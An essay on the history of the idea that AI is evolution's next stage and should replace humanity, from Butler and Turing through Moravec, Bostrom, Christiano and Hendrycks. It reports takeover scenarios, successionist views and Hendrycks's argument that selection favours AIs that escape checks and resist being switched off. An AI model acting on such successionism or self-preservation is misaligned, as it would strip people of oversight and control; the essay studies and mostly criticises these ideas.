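# Is AI the next stage of evolution, and should it replace humanity?

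## How machines came to be seen as evolution's next stage, 1863–1999

In 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler published the idea that machines are the next stage of evolution and will one day take over from humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its modern form in 1988, and the rapid progress of artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2020s has led AI researchers to actively dispute it. Succession here means that control of the future, or existence itself, passes from humans to AI. Successionism is the view that this would be good or fitting, even if humans die out.

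Writers on this subject usually make two claims together. The inevitability claim, which is factual, is that AI will replace humans whatever people choose. The fittingness claim, which is moral, is that this replacement would be right or good. Neither implies the other. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but that doesn't make the outcome good. Someone could also think that AI successors would be wonderful and still expect frightened governments to stop them. The one connection is that if replacement is truly inevitable, nobody has a duty to prevent it, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible, though the outcome could still be terrible.

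Both claims depend on what "evolution" means. Natural selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies become more common. It needs variation, inheritance and unequal rates of copying. The geneticist Walter Bodmer wrote in *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) that any replicating system that meets these conditions will evolve. The conditions don't mention flesh or DNA, which is why people can apply the idea to machines. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks based a 2023 argument on the same three conditions.

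Evolution does not imply progress. Biologists draw the history of life as a branching tree, not a ladder of stages. Humans share an ancestor with chimpanzees rather than descending from them. Today's bacteria have as long an evolutionary history as people do, and some lineages become simpler over time, such as the cave fish that lost their eyes. Calling machines the "next stage" therefore assumes an order of stages that evolution doesn't have. Machines might still displace humans, much as rats displace birds on an island, but that would not make them the next stage of human evolution.

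### Butler's war on the machines

Butler obtained Darwin's *Origin* shortly after he arrived in New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of mechanization and evolution in the nineteenth century. He was soon arguing about it in a Christchurch newspaper. In June 1863 he sent The Press the letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

Butler argued that machines were developing much faster than animals and plants, having gone from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship. He saw signs of descent in machines too. The watch had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks extinct. He wrote that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals. People also kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and he thought this power would become for machines what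 intellect is for humans. He expected people eventually to be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought people would probably live well, because the machines would need them to provide food, make repairs and, above all, help the machines reproduce.

Then he changed his tone. He argued that it was only a question of time before machines held supremacy, and so "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them". He wanted every machine destroyed. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he said, that only proved that people were already slaves.

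It is hard to tell how much of the letter was a joke, since it also imagines a fertile union between two steam engines. Taken literally, it contradicts itself, because a war on the machines is useless if nothing can stop them. Butler seems to have meant that the machines will win unless people act, and that people won't act. His last argument, that people who can't give up machines are already their slaves, is his weakest. Londoners in 1863 couldn't have given up farming either, and that did not make them slaves of wheat. Still, at the very start of the tradition, the letter separates the claim that machines will take over from the claim that they should, since Butler expected the takeover and hated it.

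In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler imagined a country that had fought this war and won. According to Sci Phi Journal, the narrator could be tried for bringing back machinery because he has a watch. Three chapters relay "The Book of the Machines", the text that led to the ban. It includes a reply to the objection that machines cannot breed without people: red clover cannot breed without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. Between the letter and the novel, Butler had also tried out the opposite view, that machines are extensions of the human body and help to shape human evolution. So the idea that humans and machines merge, instead of one replacing the other, also goes back to him.

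### Huxley's reply

Butler never claimed that the machines deserved to win. Many of his contemporaries made that kind of argument about human society, and T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, gave the classic reply in an 1893 lecture. His reply applies to machines with little change.

In *Evolution and Ethics*, Huxley granted that moral feelings evolved, but he pointed out that immoral ones did too, and that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". A tendency's evolutionary origin therefore gives no reason to prefer it. He also blamed the phrase "survival of the fittest" for confusion, because "fittest" suggests "best", when fitness depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled, the fittest survivors might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red, and no one would call that an improvement. Huxley concluded that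 ethical progress depends on combating the "cosmic process" of competition rather than imitating it.

If AI systems outcompete people, this shows that they are good at getting copied or holding on to resources under the conditions of the time. Someone who thinks the result is good needs a further argument, for example about what the machines would experience or achieve.

Huxley's critics challenged a different part of the lecture. The essayist Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), feared that human ethics might lose a fight against the whole of nature. That worry is about inevitability and doesn't refute Huxley's moral point. The philosopher John Dewey, in *Evolution and Ethics* (1898), objected to the sharp split between the two processes. He argued that people are part of nature, and that a human society is itself an environment that determines which conduct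 is fit. This seems right, and it bears on AI, since human buyers and lawmakers are a large part of the environment in which AI systems spread. But Huxley's question remains in a different form, because somebody still has to judge whether that environment rewards good things.

### Turing's shorter route

Alan Turing, the mathematician who founded much of computer science, drew on Butler in a 1951 talk connected with the BBC radio programme The '51 Society. Most of Turing (1951), *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, is about how to educate a machine. A schoolmaster would teach it through a keyboard, with one key for pleasure and another for pain, and the machine would look up how its earlier choices had turned out.

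Turing described the takeover in the last few lines. He expected that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*.

Turing's machines get ahead by learning quickly and keeping what they learn, not through natural selection. That makes his version harder to dismiss on biological grounds. But he gave no reason why superior thinking must lead to control, and very clever people often work for less clever ones. He also didn't say whether machine control would be a good thing.

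### Moravec's genetic takeover

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec, who ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied the evolutionary mechanism that Turing had left out. He borrowed it from the Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory of the origin of life. RNA and DNA are so complicated that it is difficult to see how they could have formed unaided. Cairns-Smith proposed that the first genes were clay crystals. A crystal has defects in its lattice, and if these repeat as it grows and breaks apart, the pieces inherit them. Some clays might then have come to make organic molecules that helped them spread, until one of those molecules, which stored information better, could copy itself and no longer needed the clay. Cairns-Smith called this a genetic takeover.

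Moravec thought a second takeover was under way. In *The Universal Robot*, a paper from the early 1990s, he wrote that people have two kinds of heredity, DNA and culture. Culture passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, lately, machines. He argued that it already holds far more information than the genes do and changes much faster, but still needs human bodies to carry it. The takeover will be complete, in his view, when machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. At that point, he wrote, "our DNA will find itself out of a job", a line reproduced in organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

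Tim Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a compilation of what popular science books have said about the clay theory, includes the verdict of the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. They accepted that clay crystals can multiply, but found no convincing demonstration of heredity in them and preferred to look elsewhere. The physicist Paul Davies thought the evidence for clay very thin but the principle of takeover sound, which is probably fair. Many biologists think that RNA carried genes before DNA did, which would be a takeover of a sort. Even if the principle is sound, it shows only that takeovers can happen. The precedent is also discouraging for whatever is replaced, as Richard Dawkins remarked in 1976 that if the clay theory is true, the original replicators have vanished without trace.

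Bodmer raised a more direct objection. He remembered a meeting at which Minsky, the AI pioneer John McCarthy and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. He replied that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate completely without human help, and keep getting better at it. Moravec set the same condition for a complete takeover. But machines could in principle take control without meeting it. They could run a world in which people still built the factories, much as Butler's clover flourishes even though it depends on the bee.

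Much of Moravec's book reads like a forecast of something unstoppable, but it ends by saying that people have a choice. Moravec borrowed Dawkins's image of evolution as a blind watchmaker and wrote that people could now see well enough to "guide the watchmaker's hand". He wanted them to guide it toward the machines. He imagined production moving out into the solar system while the humans who stayed behind lived on Earth in a sort of nature preserve.

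### Scaling up from the retina

Unlike Butler and Turing, Moravec tried to estimate how much computing power a human mind needs and when that much would become cheap. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it well and robot vision programs already did similar work.

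The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement at one point of the image, and it refreshes them about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. So matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives

1 billion × 100,000 = 100 trillion instructions per second.

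Moravec then checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because the only reason to choose a thirtieth, rather than a third or a thousandth, is that it makes the numbers match.

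The scaling step is also loose, since the choice of method can change the result a hundredfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the 1970s he had put the brain at about 1 trillion operations per second by counting switching events. In the 1988 book, he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10 trillion. Switching to volume raised the estimate to 100 trillion. Scaling by neurons with the counts in the 1998 paper (100 million in the retina, 100 billion in the brain) gives 1 trillion.

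This hardly damages the forecast, because even a hundredfold error shifts the date by only seven to ten years. Computer power was doubling every 12 to 18 months, and a hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 trillion instructions per second before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers that went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, does about 105 trillion arithmetic operations per second. Those operations are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions, but his forecast was excellent for one made 27 years ahead.

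Predictions about what machines would be able to do have a more mixed record. *The Universal Robot* predicted robots with the brainpower of a reptile by 2010, robots that learn like a small mammal by 2020, robots that rehearse actions in simulation by 2030, and human-like reasoning in the 2030s. *Rise of the Robots* predicted that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. Moravec expected the fastest progress to come from building minds from the bottom up, starting with seeing and moving. Instead, reasoning came first, and earlier than he predicted. As of December 2026, AI systems that learned mostly from text have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Moravec also expected an all-purpose household robot in the first decade of the century, but none arrived in that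 decade.

He also underestimated how much computation training would take. He did foresee that big computers would do the learning and send the results to smaller ones, and he guessed that the big ones might be 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. One of Moravec's brain-sized computers would need more than 6,000 years for that, and his factory supercomputer would need more than six. In the peer commentary on the 1998 paper, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998) keeps online, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the argument implied that one could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. The other researchers were not fired, but AI development has since roughly followed the first part of that idea,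 with computers concentrated in a few laboratories.

Moravec's forecast therefore deserves credit as a forecast of capability, but it doesn't show that replacement is inevitable. Replacement requires machines that can do every human job, and it also depends on whether people hand over those jobs and the control that goes with them.

### Joining the machines

Moravec knew that many readers would not want to watch their successors from a nature preserve, so he proposed uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, as an alternative. In his scenario, a robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that simulates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation. When the two feel the same, the surgeon removes the tissue and repeats the process on the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on the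 computer.

This relies on what Moravec called pattern identity, the view that a person is a pattern and survives wherever the pattern does. But a machine could run the same pattern while the original brain stayed intact. Two people would then have an equal claim to be the patient, and it's not obvious why destroying one should make the other more genuine. A faithful copy of a particular person could also require a good deal more computing power than the retina estimate suggests. That estimate is for efficient programs that do the same work as brain tissue, and it allows about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one.

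Brad Leithauser (1989) reviewed Moravec's book for the New Yorker in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a title taken from Moravec's remark about where his loyalties lay. Leithauser complained that Moravec assumed machines can duplicate minds and skipped the debate over whether they can. He also suspected that mortality shapes human life so deeply that people would make themselves extinct by becoming immortal. Moravec's story of an uploaded patient rather supports him. The patient thinks 10,000 times faster than before, turns down the capacity for boredom and adds memory, until old friends complain that the patient has become more like the machines. "That's life," Moravec commented. If enough people changed this way, merging with machines would be hard to distinguish from being slowly replaced by them.

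Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the distinction didn't matter much. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he argued for changing the brain because it learns too slowly. He cited experiments in which people retained no more than about two bits of information per second. At that rate, twelve hours of learning a day for a hundred years would come to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold. Minsky concluded that people would add electronics to their brains and in time replace every part, turning themselves into machines. Natural selection would give way to an "unnatural selection" that works from explicit plans and can pass on acquired traits. He thought talk of "us" and "them" would then make little sense, and he answered his title's question, "Yes, but they will be our children."

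Gradual replacement may preserve the people who go through it, but not those who decline. Minsky's own account suggests that many would decline. When he presented these ideas to audiences, at least three quarters seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough. He found this worrisome, but it could also be taken as their answer to the proposal. The argument also doesn't cover machines built from scratch, since they wouldn't be continuations of any person.

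The inventor Ray Kurzweil has done the most to popularize the idea that humans will merge with AI, from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) onward. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) restates his forecast that AI will reach human level by 2029, that in the 2030s microscopic robots in the bloodstream will link the brain's outer layers to computers elsewhere, and that by 2045 this will have multiplied human intelligence a millionfold. On this view nobody gets replaced, because the AI becomes part of the people. But when the book appeared, brain implants were in trials with small numbers of patients, while hundreds of millions of people were already using AI. If AI passes human level years before a working link exists, the machines will be separate and more capable in the meantime, and merger will give people no protection during those years. And in a mind that is a million parts machine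 to one part brain, the human share would be nominal.

### Are they children?

Moravec and Minsky both called the machines children, and others still use the word. Hanson used it in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), whose subtitle calls AIs "our artificial descendants", and the computer scientist Richard Sutton makes a similar claim of kinship. Some people now mean it almost literally. Spinney's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) reports that the host of a Silicon Valley dinner marveled to his guests that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

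Moravec gave reasons for calling intelligent machines our children. He wrote that they are learning human skills, sharing human goals and taking shape from human values. The first claim has held up well, since today's models learn from an enormous body of human writing. The other two are in doubt because alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value, has no reliable solution. A human child is born with human emotions, while a machine has whatever its training leaves in it. *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?*, an old online post, argued that such minds would not think or feel like humans because they would face different problems of survival. That conclusion may be too quick, given how much the machines learn from people, but we should settle the question by examining them, and calling them children beforehand assumes the answer.

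Even if the kinship is real, it wouldn't justify succession. Parents make way for their children because parents inevitably age and die, and their children can outlive them. Humanity as a whole doesn't age in that sense. It already has human children, who would also lose their place.

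## Whether machine successors would be worth having, 2000–2019

Moravec focused mostly on when intelligent machines would arrive, and more or less assumed they would be worthy heirs. Over the next two decades, other writers questioned that assumption. A machine civilization could be brilliant and last for billions of years without containing anyone who enjoyed it, and then it's hard to see what good its takeover would do.

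### Reasons to welcome the machines

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains, thought people would go to war over whether to build "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects. *The Artilect War*, a paper that summarizes his 2005 book of the same name, predicts a bitter split between Cosmists, who would want to build artilects, and Terrans, who would want to stop the Cosmists. A third camp, the Cyborgs, would add components to their own brains until they became artilects themselves. The Terrans fear that artilects might one day regard humans as a pest. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay on how the conflict would unfold, the Terrans end up trying to exterminate the Cosmists to save the species, and the Cosmists arm themselves because they see it coming. De Garis expected a war between people, rather than Butler's war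 on the machines, and thought it would kill billions.

The Cosmists' case depends on scale. De Garis imagined a machine small enough to hold that stores one bit on every atom. It could flip about 10⁴⁰ bits a second, against perhaps 10¹⁶ for a human brain, which makes it a trillion trillion times faster. He wrote that the prospect of building such beings filled him with religious awe. But capacity is a poor measure of worth, since we don't think a person with twice the memory of another counts for twice as much.

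Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", used the word Cosmism for a gentler view. His book *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) offers a practical philosophy for a posthuman age, based on joy, growth and choice. He also wrote ten Cosmist convictions with the futurist Giulio Prisco. The first, as quoted in Cannon's *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism* (2010), is that humans will merge with technology. In *What Is Cosmism?* (2009), Goertzel argued that today's value systems would not survive the coming changes and would be terrible guides through them. He expected Cosmism to look silly one day, along with every other "legacy human" philosophy, and doubted that he would shed any tears for it. But if every present standard is due to go, nobody can say today that the result will be better. Keeping joy, growth and choice as standards would avoid this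 problem, but then a great deal would depend on whether the machines cared about them.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, saw little reason for humans and machines to fight, because he expected the machines to leave Earth. He wrote in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* that space is hostile to humans but friendly to suitable robots, and offers far more resources than Earth's biosphere. He pointed out in a speech covered by TelecomTV's *Moonshot* that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. In a 2016 talk he predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, and AI throughout the galaxy a few million years later. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* quotes him as saying that humans will not play a big role there, "but that's ok". He explained in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*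 that the universe will be taking its next great step toward complexity, and that people should be delighted to be part of it. This is a weak reason, because greater complexity is not always welcome.

Schmidhuber also thought people would be safe. He told BCG that superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in other superintelligent AIs, just as frogs are mostly interested in other frogs. People don't kill ants just because people are smarter, but they have poured concrete over ant nests and wiped out many species without any ill will. The machines would also start out on Earth and need its metals and factories first. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, the cryptographer Hal Finney (1997) compared de Garis's future with Moravec's, in which AIs also move into space, and noted that Moravec expected the resulting stability to be temporary. Schmidhuber said in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber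 on risks from AI* that attempts to allow only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed", because users will give AIs many conflicting goals, and physics and resources will settle which ones prevail. If so, the AIs that prevail may not leave Earth alone.

### Lovelock's cool planet

James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed the Gaia hypothesis that the Earth and its living things form one self-regulating system, thought the machines would stay and look after life. In his book *Novacene* (2019), these "cyborgs" are fully electronic beings that develop from today's AI. He regarded them as the next step in natural selection because they can reproduce and evolve, according to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*. He also thought that the Earth was probably the only place in the cosmos that had come to know itself, and that people were about to pass on "the gift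 of knowing", as quoted by Resurgence.

Lovelock based his estimate of the cyborgs' thinking speed on how fast signals travel. A signal covers about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond along a wire and in a millisecond along a nerve. In theory, electronic life could therefore think a million times faster than people, the figure given in *James Lovelock at 100*. He expected a smaller advantage in practice, telling Discover it would be at least 10,000-fold (*At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*). Even that estimate is rough, because the speed of a thought also depends on how many steps it takes.

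His argument for peace is that electronic beings will protect organic life in their own interest, because they too need a cool planet and couldn't maintain one by themselves. The Sun is slowly getting hotter, and living things keep the Earth cooler than it would otherwise be by drawing down carbon dioxide and evaporating water. The NZ Herald reports that he compared a slate roof on a hot day with the much cooler conifer next to it.

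Lovelock's argument, if it is right, gives the machines a reason to keep forests and algae, because they cool the planet. It gives them less reason to keep people, who do very little of the cooling and have lately been heating the planet up. Lovelock told Science Focus that the human contribution is more a matter of intelligence than metabolism, but the cyborgs would be more intelligent than people. The Economist notes that humans might be kept only as pets. The machines' need for other living things may also be temporary. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, Lovelock wrote that they would need the organic world "initially at least". Beings that think 10,000 times faster than people might well find something more convenient than trees, such as mirrors in orbit, or move somewhere colder. When Discover asked about the Sun eventually overheating the Earth, Lovelock answered that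 cyborgs may not worry about a future that seems so distant to them.

### Values with a piece missing

Lovelock expected cyborgs to want a cool planet, and Schmidhuber expected AIs to want knowledge and resources, but neither explained why the machines would want anything that makes a future good. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that by default they won't. His *Value is Fragile* (2009) claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals derived reliably and in detail from human morals.

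Yudkowsky would have been happy with a galaxy of strange, nonhuman beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thought such a future needs many ingredients, and that leaving out even one could ruin it. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the feeling of discovery or love, but didn't care whether it was about anything real, would live in a pleasant illusion. A third mind might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether this was possible.

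Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence that doesn't care about novelty would have no reason to start, because a mind judges changes to its goals by the goals it already has. He also argued that it wouldn't develop human-like boredom just because exploration is useful. Any mind has to explore its options to some extent, but an efficient one can stop when more searching isn't worthwhile, and then repeat the best thing it has found. Humans like novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve. He thought that people who trust the future to turn out well on its own are implicitly picturing aliens with human virtues such as curiosity.

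Some readers thought this was too pessimistic. In the comments collected under *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one reader asked whether the universe had just been very lucky to produce human-like values. Another suggested that anything that evolves can be destroyed, so evolved beings will at least value protecting themselves. But this reader granted that a designed machine could have any goal.

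*On the fragility of values* makes a more technical objection. Let U be a complete measure of what humans value, and let W be an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips. A machine that maximizes U + W still produces a good world, as long as it can increase U using few resources, because U counts toward the total. Adding an unrelated goal therefore does less damage than leaving out a human value, and the fragile step is specifying U correctly. A commenter added that something can be produced in large quantities without being anyone's goal, as carbon dioxide is in the modern economy.

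Yudkowsky seems right that nothing guarantees a correction. His claim of "almost nothing of worth" is harder to defend, because it assumes a machine that pursues one fixed goal to the extreme and lacks some human value entirely. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later post, suggests that much of the intuition may come from picturing every unaligned AI as a paperclip maximizer.

### Competition without enjoyment

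The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), how the future could lose what makes it valuable without anybody designing a bad mind. He attacked what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution has produced better and better things and so will continue to. He argued that observers can only find themselves on planets where life went well enough to produce them. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, observers on the rest would still see a record of success. And even if past progress was no accident, it could stop.

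In Bostrom's first scenario, people upload their minds and make copies. Researchers then learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload that needs arithmetic can buy it from a specialist, and later it can outsource language and even decisions about its own life. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out. The most productive arrangements may eventually not resemble a human mind at all. They may be more like corporations, which do complicated things but, most people believe, feel nothing. Such a world would be rich and technologically impressive, but in a sense it would be "an uninhabited society".

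In the second scenario, our successors are still conscious but no longer enjoy anything. People like dancing, jokes and friendship because a taste for these things helped their ancestors, but it may not help in a future economy. Bostrom pointed out that people today are far from maximizing their offspring. If they were, many more men would try to donate to sperm banks. People can live this way because human reproduction is slow and the economy has grown faster than the population. Uploads could double their numbers in days. Incomes would then fall toward subsistence, and anyone who spent time on things other than work would be at a disadvantage.

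One reply is that useless, showy behavior is common in nature. A peacock's tail works as proof of health because it is a burden to grow and carry, and play and art might survive among machines for the same reason. Bostrom doubted this because machines don't need to court mates and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. Some displays of this kind, such as gang violence, are also worthless in themselves.

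Perhaps a better reply is that any sufficiently capable mind may be conscious, in which case mindless outsourcers couldn't exist, but nobody knows whether this is true. Goertzel went further in *Some Cosmist Principles* (2010), which includes the idea that everything that exists has some form of awareness. But if rocks have this awareness too, it gives us no reason to expect that machines would enjoy their existence. Bostrom claimed only that the bad outcomes are possible and that evolution won't necessarily prevent them.

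He returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called the uninhabited society "a Disneyland without children". In another passage, available online as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, he warned readers not to project their own feelings onto a digital worker. A person would hate to work constantly and never see family again, but the worker might not.

Bostrom agreed with Huxley that success in competition is no evidence of value, and he wanted people to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that enjoy life. A country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so he thought the change would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. He said this could be a democratic world government or a stable alliance of leading powers, but it could also be a dictatorship, which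 is a serious drawback.

### Page, Musk and the speciesism charge

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described an argument he heard at a party between Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk. Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things will almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking how Page could be sure that digital minds wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Tegmark reported that Page at times called Musk a speciesist, meaning someone who gives a being less moral weight merely because of its species.

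Musk tells a harsher version. He took the stand in Oakland on April 28, 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk had told the story before, including to his biographer Walter Isaacson, but never under oath. *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* notes that Page had not commented. The story also helped Musk's case, because he presents the insult "speciesist" as the reason OpenAI exists. Tegmark is not neutral either, since Musk had given $10 million to his Future of Life Institute, but he published his account seven years before the lawsuit. Both men report that Page used the word "speciesist", but only Musk, who has an interest in the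 matter, reports the remark about extinction.

The charge would be fair against someone who dismissed a conscious machine just because it runs on silicon. It doesn't apply to Bostrom, who wrote that whether a mind runs on silicon or neurons seems to make no fundamental moral difference, and who worried that nobody would be conscious. And if machines do deserve equal consideration, killing people to make room for them is no better than killing machines to make room for people.

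Tegmark's book also describes twelve possible futures, several of which show what an AI takeover could be like. In the "conquerors" scenario, the AIs decide that humans are a threat or a waste of resources and get rid of them. In "descendants", humans also die out, but gradually and in comfort, and they regard the AIs as worthy children. A "zookeeper" AI keeps some humans alive, and they are miserable. A "benevolent dictator" or a "protector god" also holds the power but uses it for people's benefit. In other scenarios, humans share the world with superintelligent machines under a system of property rights, keep one locked up as an "enslaved god", or never build one.

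People who welcome succession usually imagine the machines as our descendants, while people who fear it imagine them as conquerors. Either way, machines remain and humans don't. How the last humans are treated matters a great deal to them, but it doesn't settle whether the machines have lives worth living. Even a willing last generation could be handing the world to Bostrom's mindless outsourcers, and it might never find out, since a machine can behave charmingly without feeling anything.

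### Christiano's good successor

In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, considered which AIs would be good successors to humanity. He separated the question of whether an AI is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake, from the question of whether it would do good things with the universe. People tend to merge the two, but an AI might be able to suffer, and so deserve kindness, and still be a terrible successor. Christiano thought that people who compare AIs with children could just as well compare them with corporations, and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxy in pursuit of something like profit. He also worried that companies would soon be able to build AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic, and that anyone who objected to handing them control would look monstrous.

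He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned future is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9,

so a good successor has to be worth at least nine-tenths as much as aligned AI. Christiano guessed that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms might recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing at alignment, though he said that more thought could move this to zero or above 90%. On that guess the average unaligned AI falls far short of his standard, but some might meet it.

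To show that at least some machine successors would be worth having, he imagined a deliberately implausible way of building AI. People simulate the Earth and keep restarting it until evolution produces a civilization slightly less mature than their own. Then they reveal the real world to its members and hand over control. If every civilization in the universe did this, they would all just be swapping worlds, which seems better than each of them running a 10% risk of extinction. But selfish civilizations would accept a new world and keep their old one, so the simulators should test the candidates first and release only those that would do the same for others.

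Christiano also argued from self-interest that people can't be sure they aren't in such a simulation themselves, with somebody watching how they treat the civilizations they create. If they are, being generous might get them out.

This last step weakens the test, because if generosity earns release, a selfish civilization that suspects it is in a simulation has every reason to act generously until it is free. Christiano saw the problem and said that the argument depends on how well the simulators can read intentions. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, an essay drafted partly with GPT-4, adds that he never defined "nice" precisely and gave no real basis for the 10% figure. Repeatedly evolving whole civilizations could also cause enormous suffering. The conclusion doesn't transfer easily to actual AI either. The simulated people have some claim to be good successors because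 they come from the same kind of process as humans did, and no company makes its models that way.

Christiano called his own scheme completely insane and an intractable way to build an AI. He treated a good but unaligned successor as a plan B in case alignment proved too hard. Even if people knew how to make one, he would still have preferred aligned AI, because it would give them time to decide what they want the future to contain. They could still hand the future over to a successor later, but if they handed it over first, they probably couldn't get it back.

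## Whether natural selection or physics makes replacement inevitable, 2022–2026

Whether machines would make good successors matters in practice only if people can still choose whether to have them. In the 2020s, some writers argued that natural selection or physics might determine the outcome instead. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thought natural selection could do so, and he wanted people to resist it. The effective accelerationists, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, appealed to thermodynamics and wanted to speed the process up.

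### Why selection might favor AIs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AIs will meet all three conditions for natural selection. AIs will vary, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. New versions will resemble old ones, because developers modify existing models, reuse training data and imitate their rivals. And some versions will spread more than others.

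His next premise is that competition weakens human choice. In his scenario, a company that checks everything its AI does is slower than a rival that doesn't, so it drops the checks after months or years without trouble. Later it gives the AI vague goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Some companies also give their AI more options by loosening "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law". Every company does this because it is afraid of falling behind, and none of them decides to hand over control.

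Hendrycks then argues that selection favors selfish traits, using "selfish" to describe behavior rather than motives. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs gets to mate with their mother sooner. Such killings cause about a quarter of cub deaths, though the lions don't plan to spread their genes. Similarly, an AI that is deeply integrated into a company's daily work is more likely to still be running years later than one that is easy to switch off, whatever motives either has, if any.

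Altruism evolved too, so perhaps AIs would evolve to be kind. Hendrycks thinks the usual mechanisms wouldn't protect people:

- Reciprocity means helping those who can return the favor. It lasts only while humans have something to offer, and people rarely cooperate with ravens.
- Kin selection favors helping a relative when the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost to the helper. People are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and this hasn't done the cows much good.
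- Group selection favors groups that work well together. Once humans slow a team down, teams made up only of AIs will beat mixed ones.

Kin and group selection could make AIs loyal to each other and hostile to people. Hendrycks also doubts that greater intelligence would make AIs moral and therefore safe. Moral truths would have to exist and be good for humans, and AIs would have to act on them.

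The weakest step in Hendrycks's argument seems to be the one from competition to selfishness. Web browsers, one of his examples of evolution outside biology, partly count against it. Microsoft stopped users from removing Internet Explorer, but it died out anyway because people found it slow and unsafe. Customers did the selecting and got a better browser. But customers can reward only what they can see, and Hendrycks points out that an AI that merely appears useful will also spread.

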